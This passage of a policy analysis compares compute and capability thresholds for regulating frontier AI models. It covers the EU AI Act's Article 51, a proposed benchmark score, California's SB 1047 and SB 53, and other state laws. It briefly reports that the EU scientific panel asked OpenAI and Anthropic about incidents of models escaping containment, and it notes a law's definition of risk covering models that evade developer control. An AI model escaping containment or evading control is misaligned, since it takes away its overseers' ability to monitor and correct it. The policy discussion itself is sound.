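Newer open-weight models pass the capability threshold by a wider margin. An August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 155, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157. Kimi K3's model card lists 104 billion active parameters. By the formula, its pre-training passed 10^25 FLOP if it used more than 16 trillion tokens. To pass 10^26, it would have needed 160 trillion, almost five times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the EU's compute threshold and below the one in US state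 laws, unless its later training used an unusually large amount of compute.

### An absolute or a relative capability line

A lawmaker could instead count a model as highly capable if it scored within, say, five points of the best model available at its release. DeepSeek-R1 would qualify because it was three points behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would not, since each was almost seven points behind, and neither would DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was more than 12 points behind.

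Under this relative line, DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table with high capability and less than 10^25 FLOP of compute. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both qualified as highly capable when they came out, so covering them then would no longer count as a mistake.

Whether an absolute or a relative line is better depends on the risk. An absolute line suits the risk that a model could help a novice make a weapon, because that help does not become harmless when a better model appears. A relative line is better for risks that nobody has identified yet, since these are most likely to appear first in the most advanced models. It would also suit a risk that shrinks as defenders gain access to better models than attackers have.

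### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that ends in mid-2025. It identified another 22 that were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Its researchers reviewed leading developers' releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, then estimated each model's compute. They counted different versions of the same trained model as one.

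Where developers disclosed too little, the researchers often estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the threshold. Deriving compute from capability also makes the two look more closely related than they are.

The 33 models include three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A text-based index such as the ECI cannot score them, so a "both" rule that relied on it would exclude them however much compute they took to train. The researchers found no models above 10^25 FLOP in audio generation, biology or game-playing.

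Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) projected how many "notable" models would exceed the higher threshold. Notable models are those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best of their time.

| Date | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, median projection | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | Not given |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
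| 2028 | 80 | Not given |
| Start of 2030 | Over 200 | 60 to 500 |

The researchers first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below it in roughly the historical pattern. The largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the low scenario, where investment levels off, and about $1 trillion in the high scenario. The median is close to the separate forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, though Epoch AI expects that number somewhat sooner.

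Both forecasts are hard to check, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most models released in 2026. In April, the news article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the lower threshold of 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

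Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models probably exceeded the compute threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first trend causes the threshold to cover models that lack frontier capabilities, and the second causes it to miss models that have them.

### Better algorithms move capable models below the threshold

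As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B took about 2.3 × 10^24, a ninefold reduction, or about threefold a year. It scored 131, slightly above GPT-4's 126.

Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At the slow end, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in about four years. At the fast end, the same drop would take less than a year and a half. Moonshot AI's models fall within this range. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Kimi K3 used training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

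This trend weakens compute-only and "both" rules most, because neither can cover a model below the compute threshold. Rebuttable presumptions and tiered schemes have the same problem if only compute can trigger them. An "either" rule can still catch these models through the capability condition, but its accuracy then depends increasingly on testing low-compute models.

Three developments go beyond ordinary gains in efficiency. Each can raise a model's ability without much effect on the compute that laws usually count.

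#### Reasoning training

DeepSeek made R1 by giving its DeepSeek-V3 model extra training in step-by-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's database, estimated compute rose from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6%, and the ECI score rose from 133 to 140.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much compute the same gain would take through scale alone. The largest took about 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 14 points higher. At that rate, a gain of almost seven points would require about five times the compute, rather than 6% more.

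The 6% may be an underestimate. Epoch AI elsewhere put the reasoning stage of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, at 20% of the base model's pre-training compute. That stage raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Even a 20% increase in compute is small for such a gain, and it would not bring a model of this size near 10^25 FLOP.

The effect also appears across the industry. The best ECI score rose by about six points a year among models without reasoning training, compared with 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration somewhat earlier, to April 2024. Larger pre-training runs and better data may also have contributed to the faster progress.

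The mismatch could shrink if developers use much more compute for reasoning training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Some of these models would then be back above the threshold under a law that counts all training stages, but not under one that counts only pre-training.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the teacher's compute to train. The student benefits from the teacher's training, but laws that count only the student's own training run leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

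Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from a larger model called Behemoth. Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 133, four points more than Llama 3.1 405B, which took 17 times as much compute. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Maverick's own training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP, but its total is well above that if the law also counts Behemoth's.

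Deciding which training compute to count is harder for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the specialists' training toward the final model's total. That decision could determine whether V4-Pro is covered, because its pre-training compute is only 3% below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

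Text written by other models causes a similar problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU counts this compute, but the revoked US executive order did not.

#### Compute spent when the model answers

A model can also do better by using more compute on each answer. DeepSeek reported that V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. It still did worse on knowledge tests and the most complex tool-use tasks. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of V4-Pro's.

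A July 2026 version of V4-Flash scored 154 on the ECI, above GPT-5. If it came from the same pre-training run as the earlier V4-Flash, as its name suggests, it outscored GPT-5 with about one twenty-sixth of GPT-5's estimated pre-training compute. Counting the compute used for later training and distillation would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

The compute needed for long answers is also falling. When working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2. Tools also make models more capable without additional training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 performed much better when it could use tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes its underlying model far better at programming by giving it access to external software.

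A training-compute threshold cannot detect any of this, but a capability test can if it allows as much thinking time and as many tools as customers get.

### Growing budgets push ordinary models above the threshold

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. If that continues, a fixed threshold that only the largest run reaches today would soon cover many models that are far from the most advanced. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP, the top of the range in 2025, to be about average for a notable model in 2030.

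By then, in Epoch AI's median scenario, a total of 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but only about 11 new models a year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, most models above the threshold will be false positives.

This trend hurts compute-only and "either" rules, because they cover every model that passes the compute threshold. A "both" rule avoids the problem by leaving out large models with modest scores. Rebuttable presumptions and tiered schemes fall in between, because a developer who shows that such a model is weak can escape the duties or face lighter ones.

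*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, calls such over-inclusion "a compliance tax". It argues that Congress should have a federal AI standards body develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. Regular updates matter as much as the switch from compute to capability, because a fixed capability threshold also becomes outdated.

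No model released before 2025 reached 145 on the ECI, but about nine in ten of the models that Epoch AI has scored from those released in the first eight months of 2026 reached it. One of them is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has only about three billion active parameters and would have had to pre-train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

With a fixed line at 145, an "either" rule would therefore soon cover almost every new general-purpose model, including small ones. Once nearly every model passes the capability test, a "both" rule would cover nearly the same models as the compute threshold alone. It would then lose its protection against growing budgets and still miss capable models trained with little compute.

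Regulators could prevent this by raising the capability threshold as models improve, but a model that can help make a weapon might then no longer be covered by the law, even though it is no safer. A fixed threshold on a test of that ability would keep it covered. For an "either" rule, this suggests letting the compute threshold rise with training budgets while keeping the thresholds for specific dangerous abilities fixed.

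## The EU AI Act's "either" rule for systemic risk

The EU AI Act already applies an "either" rule to developers, whom it calls providers. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties, if it meets either of the two conditions in Article 51. The article's only numerical threshold is for training compute, but high compute is not itself one of the conditions.

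### The conditions in Article 51

The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a European Commission page that follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, amended other parts of the Act but not this article.

A model qualifies under paragraph 1 on either of two grounds. Under point (a), it must have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under point (b), the Commission must decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists.

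Compute appears only in paragraph 2, which presumes that a model has the capabilities described in point (a) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it can adopt without putting the Act through the full legislative process again.

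The structure has two levels:

model with systemic risk = high-impact capabilities OR designation by the Commission

evidence of high-impact capabilities = test results OR compute above 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider disproves the presumption

The Act uses compute only on the second level, as evidence of capability. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one, which benchmarks should supplement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) likewise summarises the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Under the revoked US executive order, by contrast, crossing the compute threshold was enough to trigger the reporting duty.

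The compute threshold determines who has to prove what about a model's capabilities. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the present threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, that presumption would no longer apply. GPT-5 could still be classed as a model with systemic risk, but someone would first have to show through tests that it had those capabilities.

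Providers may have to judge their models' capabilities themselves. Article 52(1) requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the condition in point (a), which is about capabilities. A provider whose model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore can't assume that the duties don't apply. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the office, reports that the office expected providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves.

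### Designation under Annex XIII

For designation under point (b), the Commission has to consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives them in full:

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data |
| (c) | Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy |
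| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools |
| (f) | Reach in the EU market |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

The Commission can therefore also consider compute when deciding whether to designate a model, with no minimum amount. For example, it could count 9 × 10^24 FLOP in favour of designation, even though that amount is too low to trigger the presumption.

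The last two criteria measure a model's reach rather than its ability. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number does not automatically classify the model, because the Commission also weighs other criteria. But the Commission could designate a model of modest ability because so many businesses depend on it. The EU's Joint Research Centre commissioned a separate study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

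Adding a condition to an "either" rule usually brings in more harmless models. Designation limits that effect because the Commission decides each case. It also leaves providers uncertain, since the annex gives the criteria no weights and, apart from the figure for business users, no numbers. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act serves less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. This criticism applies more to point (b) than to the compute presumption, which any provider can check against its own records. The Commission could make the criteria more precise, since Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update them by delegated act.

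### Why point (a) has no settled test

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is a relative threshold that rises as the best models improve. But the definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, which capabilities to compare, or how close a model must come to match them. Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, although paragraph 1 doesn't contain a number.

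The definition also compares models with one another instead of measuring danger. The hypothetical model that used only 10^24 FLOP but gives real help with building a weapon may be far behind the leading models in general ability. On the most natural reading, it would then not meet point (a), and the Commission would have to designate it under point (b) as having an equivalent impact.

The European Commission has said the AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models. Until it does, a provider below 10^25 FLOP must assess its model without an official score to compare it with.

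### A proposed score

Hobbhahn and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for filling this gap. They combine several benchmark results into one score and compare it with a reference model's score.

The example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro; GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour; MATH-level-5, the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks. The full proposal adds two benchmarks in which the model works as an agent, one on repairing software and one on machine-learning engineering.

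The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements in a few. The regulator starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It standardises each column by subtracting the mean and dividing by a measure of spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this component as general capability.

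If p is a benchmark's weight in that component, m its mean and s its spread, a model with result x gains p × (x − m) / s from the benchmark. Adding up the four contributions and collecting the constants gives:

score = (MMLU-Pro × 2.60) + (GPQA-diamond × 3.27) + (MATH-level-5 × 2.30) + (HumanEval × 1.98) − 5.25

The results go in as fractions, so 70% is 0.70. The line is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the study chose arbitrarily as its reference model. Two hypothetical models show how the formula works:

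| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.37 | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | No |

For model A, the sum is 1.82 + 1.635 + 1.38 + 1.782 − 5.25 = 1.37. For model B, it is 1.69 + 1.373 + 1.15 + 1.742 − 5.25 = 0.71. Model B would need to score about 2.8 percentage points higher on every benchmark to reach the threshold.

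The study also includes a simpler version that is close to a plain average, because the four benchmarks have nearly equal influence. GPT-4o averages 64%, model A 67.5% and model B 61%, so the verdicts are the same. A plain average would be easier to explain to a court, and providers could check it without statistics.

Either version lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. In the study's data, the first component captured 69% of the variation between models. The remaining 31% includes differences in what models are good at, which a single score ignores.

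### How the score performed on real models

Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the formula to 33 models, of which nine scored at least as high as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above the line, with an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, while Llama 3.1 405B used more than ten times as much compute and scored 0.52. Article 51 presumes that the Llama model has high-impact capabilities, but DeepSeek-V3 would be classified as posing systemic risk only if someone relied on a test or the Commission designated it.

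The number of models above the line depends heavily on the reference model. If the regulator used OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, two of the 33 models would qualify instead of nine. The study suggests that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Its method can rank models but can't determine the cutoff for the most advanced ones, and the study leaves the choice of reference to the enforcement authority.

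The ranking was fairly stable. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results changed the order of only about 2% of all pairs of models, and leaving out any one benchmark reversed about 4%. But small errors can move models near a legal line from one side to the other. Errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would move a score by about 0.13 on average, and would put Mistral Large, which scored 0.94, above the line about a third of the time. With the weights rounded to two decimal places, as published, GPT-4o scores 0.98, which is below the line based on its own performance.

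Larger errors came from the way the tests were run. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, lower than almost every other model, because it kept reaching its token limit before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scores seven points above DeepSeek-V3. The results also list Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH-level-5, higher than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. That can't be right for a model that scored 8% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results, which may explain the figure. They call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

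The DeepSeek-R1 result is the more serious concern for a regulator because a fixed test procedure, although it limits cheating, can underestimate a new type of model. A model that reasons at length before answering needs a larger token allowance than the models the procedure was written for. A regulator would have to investigate implausibly low scores before treating them as evidence of low capability.

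### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Under the proposal, the regulator would replace a benchmark once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. It could lower that maximum if some of the official answers are wrong.

According to the study, HumanEval was probably saturated by May 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 97% on it and 95% on MATH-level-5, which left later models little room to improve on either benchmark. In February 2025, the researchers judged that GPQA-diamond was clearly not saturated, as the best result in their table was o1-preview's 72%. In November 2025, Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. The best result on MMLU-Pro was 81%, but the researchers expected that benchmark to saturate soon. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 are therefore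 of little use for identifying today's most advanced models, and GPQA-diamond is nearly as limited.

Under the formula, a perfect model would score 4.90, a model with 97% on every benchmark would score 4.60, and one with 99% would score 4.80. The difference of 0.2 between the last two is about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, and mistakes in the answer keys could account for much of it. These benchmarks can still show that a model has passed GPT-4o, but a relative definition requires a comparison with the current leaders.

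Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months. Changing the benchmarks produces new weights, so old and new scores aren't comparable and the regulator has to retest the reference model. As the threshold rises, older models can drop out of the class, which Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a normal result of defining the class by the most advanced models.

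### The debate over 10^25

Calls to change the compute threshold began before providers' obligations applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that the French government had asked the Commission, in a document dated 20 January 2025, to update the threshold, the criteria and the indicators by 2 August that year, when the obligations were due to start. The threshold was still 10^25 after that date.

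By the summer, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider programme to simplify digital law.

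Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26 FLOP for a different reason. They wanted the AI Office to focus on only as many models as it could evaluate properly. They also wanted it to review the threshold twice a year. They acknowledged that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with models of a given strength are reasons to raise it.

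They also described a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest run among the twelve models compared earlier is Grok 4's, at a speculative 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. It would still cover GPT-5 but would drop GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. This design follows the Act's relative definition more closely than a fixed number does, but providers would depend on an estimate of a competitor's training compute, which the competitor may never have published.

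The Commission has said that it may change the compute threshold or add others so that the rule continues to pick out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (February 2026) described an internal document that lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and added that a lower priority did not necessarily rule out adoption that year. The consolidated law of July kept the compute threshold at 10^25.

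This order of priorities is awkward because a higher compute threshold would make the Act rely more on tests and designation, the parts of Article 51 that lack clear criteria. In the twelve-model comparison, a threshold of 10^25 misses only DeepSeek-R1 among the models that scored within five points of the best one at their release. A threshold of 10^26 also misses GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. The Commission would need a workable capability test before it could raise the threshold that far without losing models the Act is meant to cover.

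### Enforcement through late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

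The Commission appointed the scientific panel's members only in June 2026, so the panel could not issue a qualified alert before then. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November. The members had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their containment, and had begun to plan work on evaluations and several kinds of risk. The account mentions no qualified alert, designation or change to the threshold.

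Epoch AI estimates that those two companies have both trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption already covered them and the AI Office did not need a capability test to question them. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions in August about their safety duties. Enforcement has therefore begun with companies that can be identified by compute alone.

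### Designation as a remedy for errors in the compute threshold

Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold doesn't need to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. They have a good point about the law's design. A US-style rule that depends on compute alone can't cover a model like DeepSeek-R1 until lawmakers change the threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate one exceptional model without changing the threshold for everyone else.

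However, the argument covers only one kind of error, because designation can add models to the class but not remove them. If the presumption wrongly includes a large, outdated model, its provider has to rebut the presumption or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

The Commission can designate risky models that the compute threshold misses, but they go uncaught until it does. In the example with 200 models, testing all 173 below the threshold caught another 1.4 risky ones on average. If the AI Office tested a random tenth of those 173, it would catch only 0.14 more on average, hardly better than relying on compute alone.

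Most developers publish benchmark results, and independent groups rank new models soon after release. A few of the office's staff could follow those rankings and pick out any model that performs like the leaders with much less compute. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 is easy to find this way because its strength is general and public, so a team of 36 could plausibly manage that part of the job. The team would have far more trouble finding a model with average benchmark scores and one dangerous skill, because it wouldn't stand out in any ranking.

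The duties can also take effect late, because the Commission needs evidence before it can designate a model and, according to *Recital 111*, a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release. The delay can be decisive for an open-weight model, because the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Providers could avoid the delay by assessing their own models under point (a) before release, but they have little reason to conclude that a model below the compute threshold matches the most advanced ones when there is no official test that could show they were wrong.

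A published test would change that even if the Commission never designated a model. With a formula and cutoff like those in the proposal, a provider, a competitor, a journalist or the AI Office could calculate a model's score in a few days. A provider that stayed silent about a score of 1.37 would be taking an obvious legal risk. For models with strong general abilities, the case for tolerating an imperfect compute threshold therefore depends more on whether the Commission publishes a test and keeps it up to date than on how often it designates models.

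## "Either" rules in American bills and proposals

American legislators considered "either" rules before the EU AI Act became law, but the frontier AI laws they have enacted don't contain one. California came closest in 2024, when its Senate passed a bill covering models that met either a compute condition or an expected-performance condition, but the Assembly's version replaced the performance condition with a cost condition. The state laws enacted since pair compute with the developer's revenue.

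### The Center for AI Policy's proposals

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a definition of advanced AI that covered any model whose training compute, training cost or score on a benchmark exceeded a set threshold. The compute and cost conditions cover mostly the same models, because developers pay for training by the chip-hour. The benchmark was therefore the condition most likely to add models that were cheap to train.

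Critics objected that the benchmark threshold would soon cover ordinary models. Later scores support this objection, since the threshold of 145 used in the earlier comparison went from covering no models to most new ones in under two years.

The extra false alarms of an "either" rule are more burdensome when the duties are heavy, as in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a full bill that would have introduced permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. The bill sorted models into tiers by capability and compute, a structure that Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *RTFB* when the bill came out. Tiers can keep the heaviest duties away from most of the models that cross the lowest threshold.

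### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original text covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to such a model on common benchmarks. It also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised this definition as more than 10^26 FLOP or similar expected performance.

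The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model that "meets either of the following criteria". The first was training compute above 10^26 operations. The second was enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Similarity would be judged on benchmarks commonly used for the leading models.

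The word "expected" mattered because some duties began before training. Before training a model that did not qualify for an exemption, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down. No test results exist at that stage, so the second criterion relied on a forecast. It could therefore apply earlier than an ordinary capability condition, but coverage depended on the kind of forecast that Heim and Koessler consider highly unreliable.

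The comparison was also hypothetical, since no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. There are two rough ways to estimate what such a model would have scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and probably used more than 3 × 10^26 operations, scored 139 and 138. Extending the trend among Meta's Llama 3.1 models to 10^26 operations gives about 133.

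The April text would cover ten of the twelve models compared earlier if its capability threshold were set anywhere between 133 and 138. The two exceptions would be GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The compute criterion alone would cover three of the twelve.

The Senate passed the "either" version in May by 32 votes to 1. In June, Wiener removed the performance criterion and added a cost condition to the compute one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the final wording. A model was covered if it required more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars" at average market prices for cloud computing. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model were also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

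MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports two concerns behind the change. Critics expected many models to pass 10^26 operations soon, and they feared that the performance criterion would gradually bring in smaller models. Wiener gave a similar reason at a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, saying "We’re not looking to cover startups".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) defended the new $100 million floor as a guarantee to smaller developers. A state agency could change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the floor.

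### How the two versions would have aged

The cost condition made little difference in 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so the compute and cost thresholds covered almost the same models. The thresholds would have diverged over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability and each operation also gets cheaper.

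The table shows how far apart the two versions could have moved. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, about the rate between GPT-4 and Gemma 3 27B, and that the inflation-adjusted price of an operation halves every two years.

| Year | Compute needed to match a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024 | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
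| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |

The first column of figures shows roughly the lowest compute at which the April text would cover a model, and the second shows the lowest at which the final text would cover one. By 2028, the two figures differ by a factor of more than 300.

Both trends create errors. Under the April text, a small model in 2028 would be covered for matching what the largest models could do four years earlier, even if that capability had become ordinary. Under the final text, a model trained on just under 4 × 10^26 operations would not be covered, even though four years of better methods would make it about as capable as a 2024 model trained on 3 × 10^28 operations.

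Zvi Mowshowitz made this second objection in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* when the amendment appeared, saying that coverage would now shrink as technology improved instead of widening. He argued that the bill's exemption for models shown to be safe had already dealt with false positives. But he expected the practical effect to be small, since the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

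The state agency could not have reversed the trend, because it could narrow coverage but not widen it beyond the cost floor. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations in 2028, a model would still have had to cost $100 million to be covered, which in the example means about 4 × 10^26 operations.

Much of the April text's problem came from the phrase "in 2024", which tied the standard to that year. A comparison with the best models at any given time, like the one in the EU AI Act, would have let older abilities drop out of the definition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so neither version took effect.

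### Compute and revenue in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three laws start from training compute, which the think tank Third Way calls the most common way for laws to define frontier models.

California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, some provisions apply to all frontier developers, but most apply only to "large" ones. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

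The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes dangerous abilities only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is based partly on what a model might do, such as evade its developer's control. That definition affects what a covered developer has to assess, but it doesn't bring any additional models under the law.

SB 53 became narrower and harder to update on its way through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions. Instead, as Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature must decide whether to act on them.

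New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold with a $100 million floor for compute costs, and also covered distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's language, and that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same language.

Deleting the cost floor stops the law's coverage from shrinking as chips get cheaper, but deleting the distillation clause leaves out student models trained with little compute, even if the teacher is a frontier model. That clause was the closest any of the three laws came to a capability condition, because a model distilled from a frontier model will probably share some of its abilities. It still would not have covered Llama 4 Maverick, whose teacher, Behemoth, was itself below the threshold.

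### What a revenue condition does to the errors

The heavy duties in these laws apply only when a model is above the compute threshold and its developer is above the revenue threshold. This is formally a "both" rule, but revenue doesn't measure anything about the model.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with 200 models, companies above the revenue line made 70% of both the risky and the harmless models. The table compares adding this revenue condition with adding the capability test, assuming that errors are independent:

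| Rule | Risky models caught | Harmless models included | Share of covered models that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Compute and revenue | 5.6 | 13.3 | 30% |
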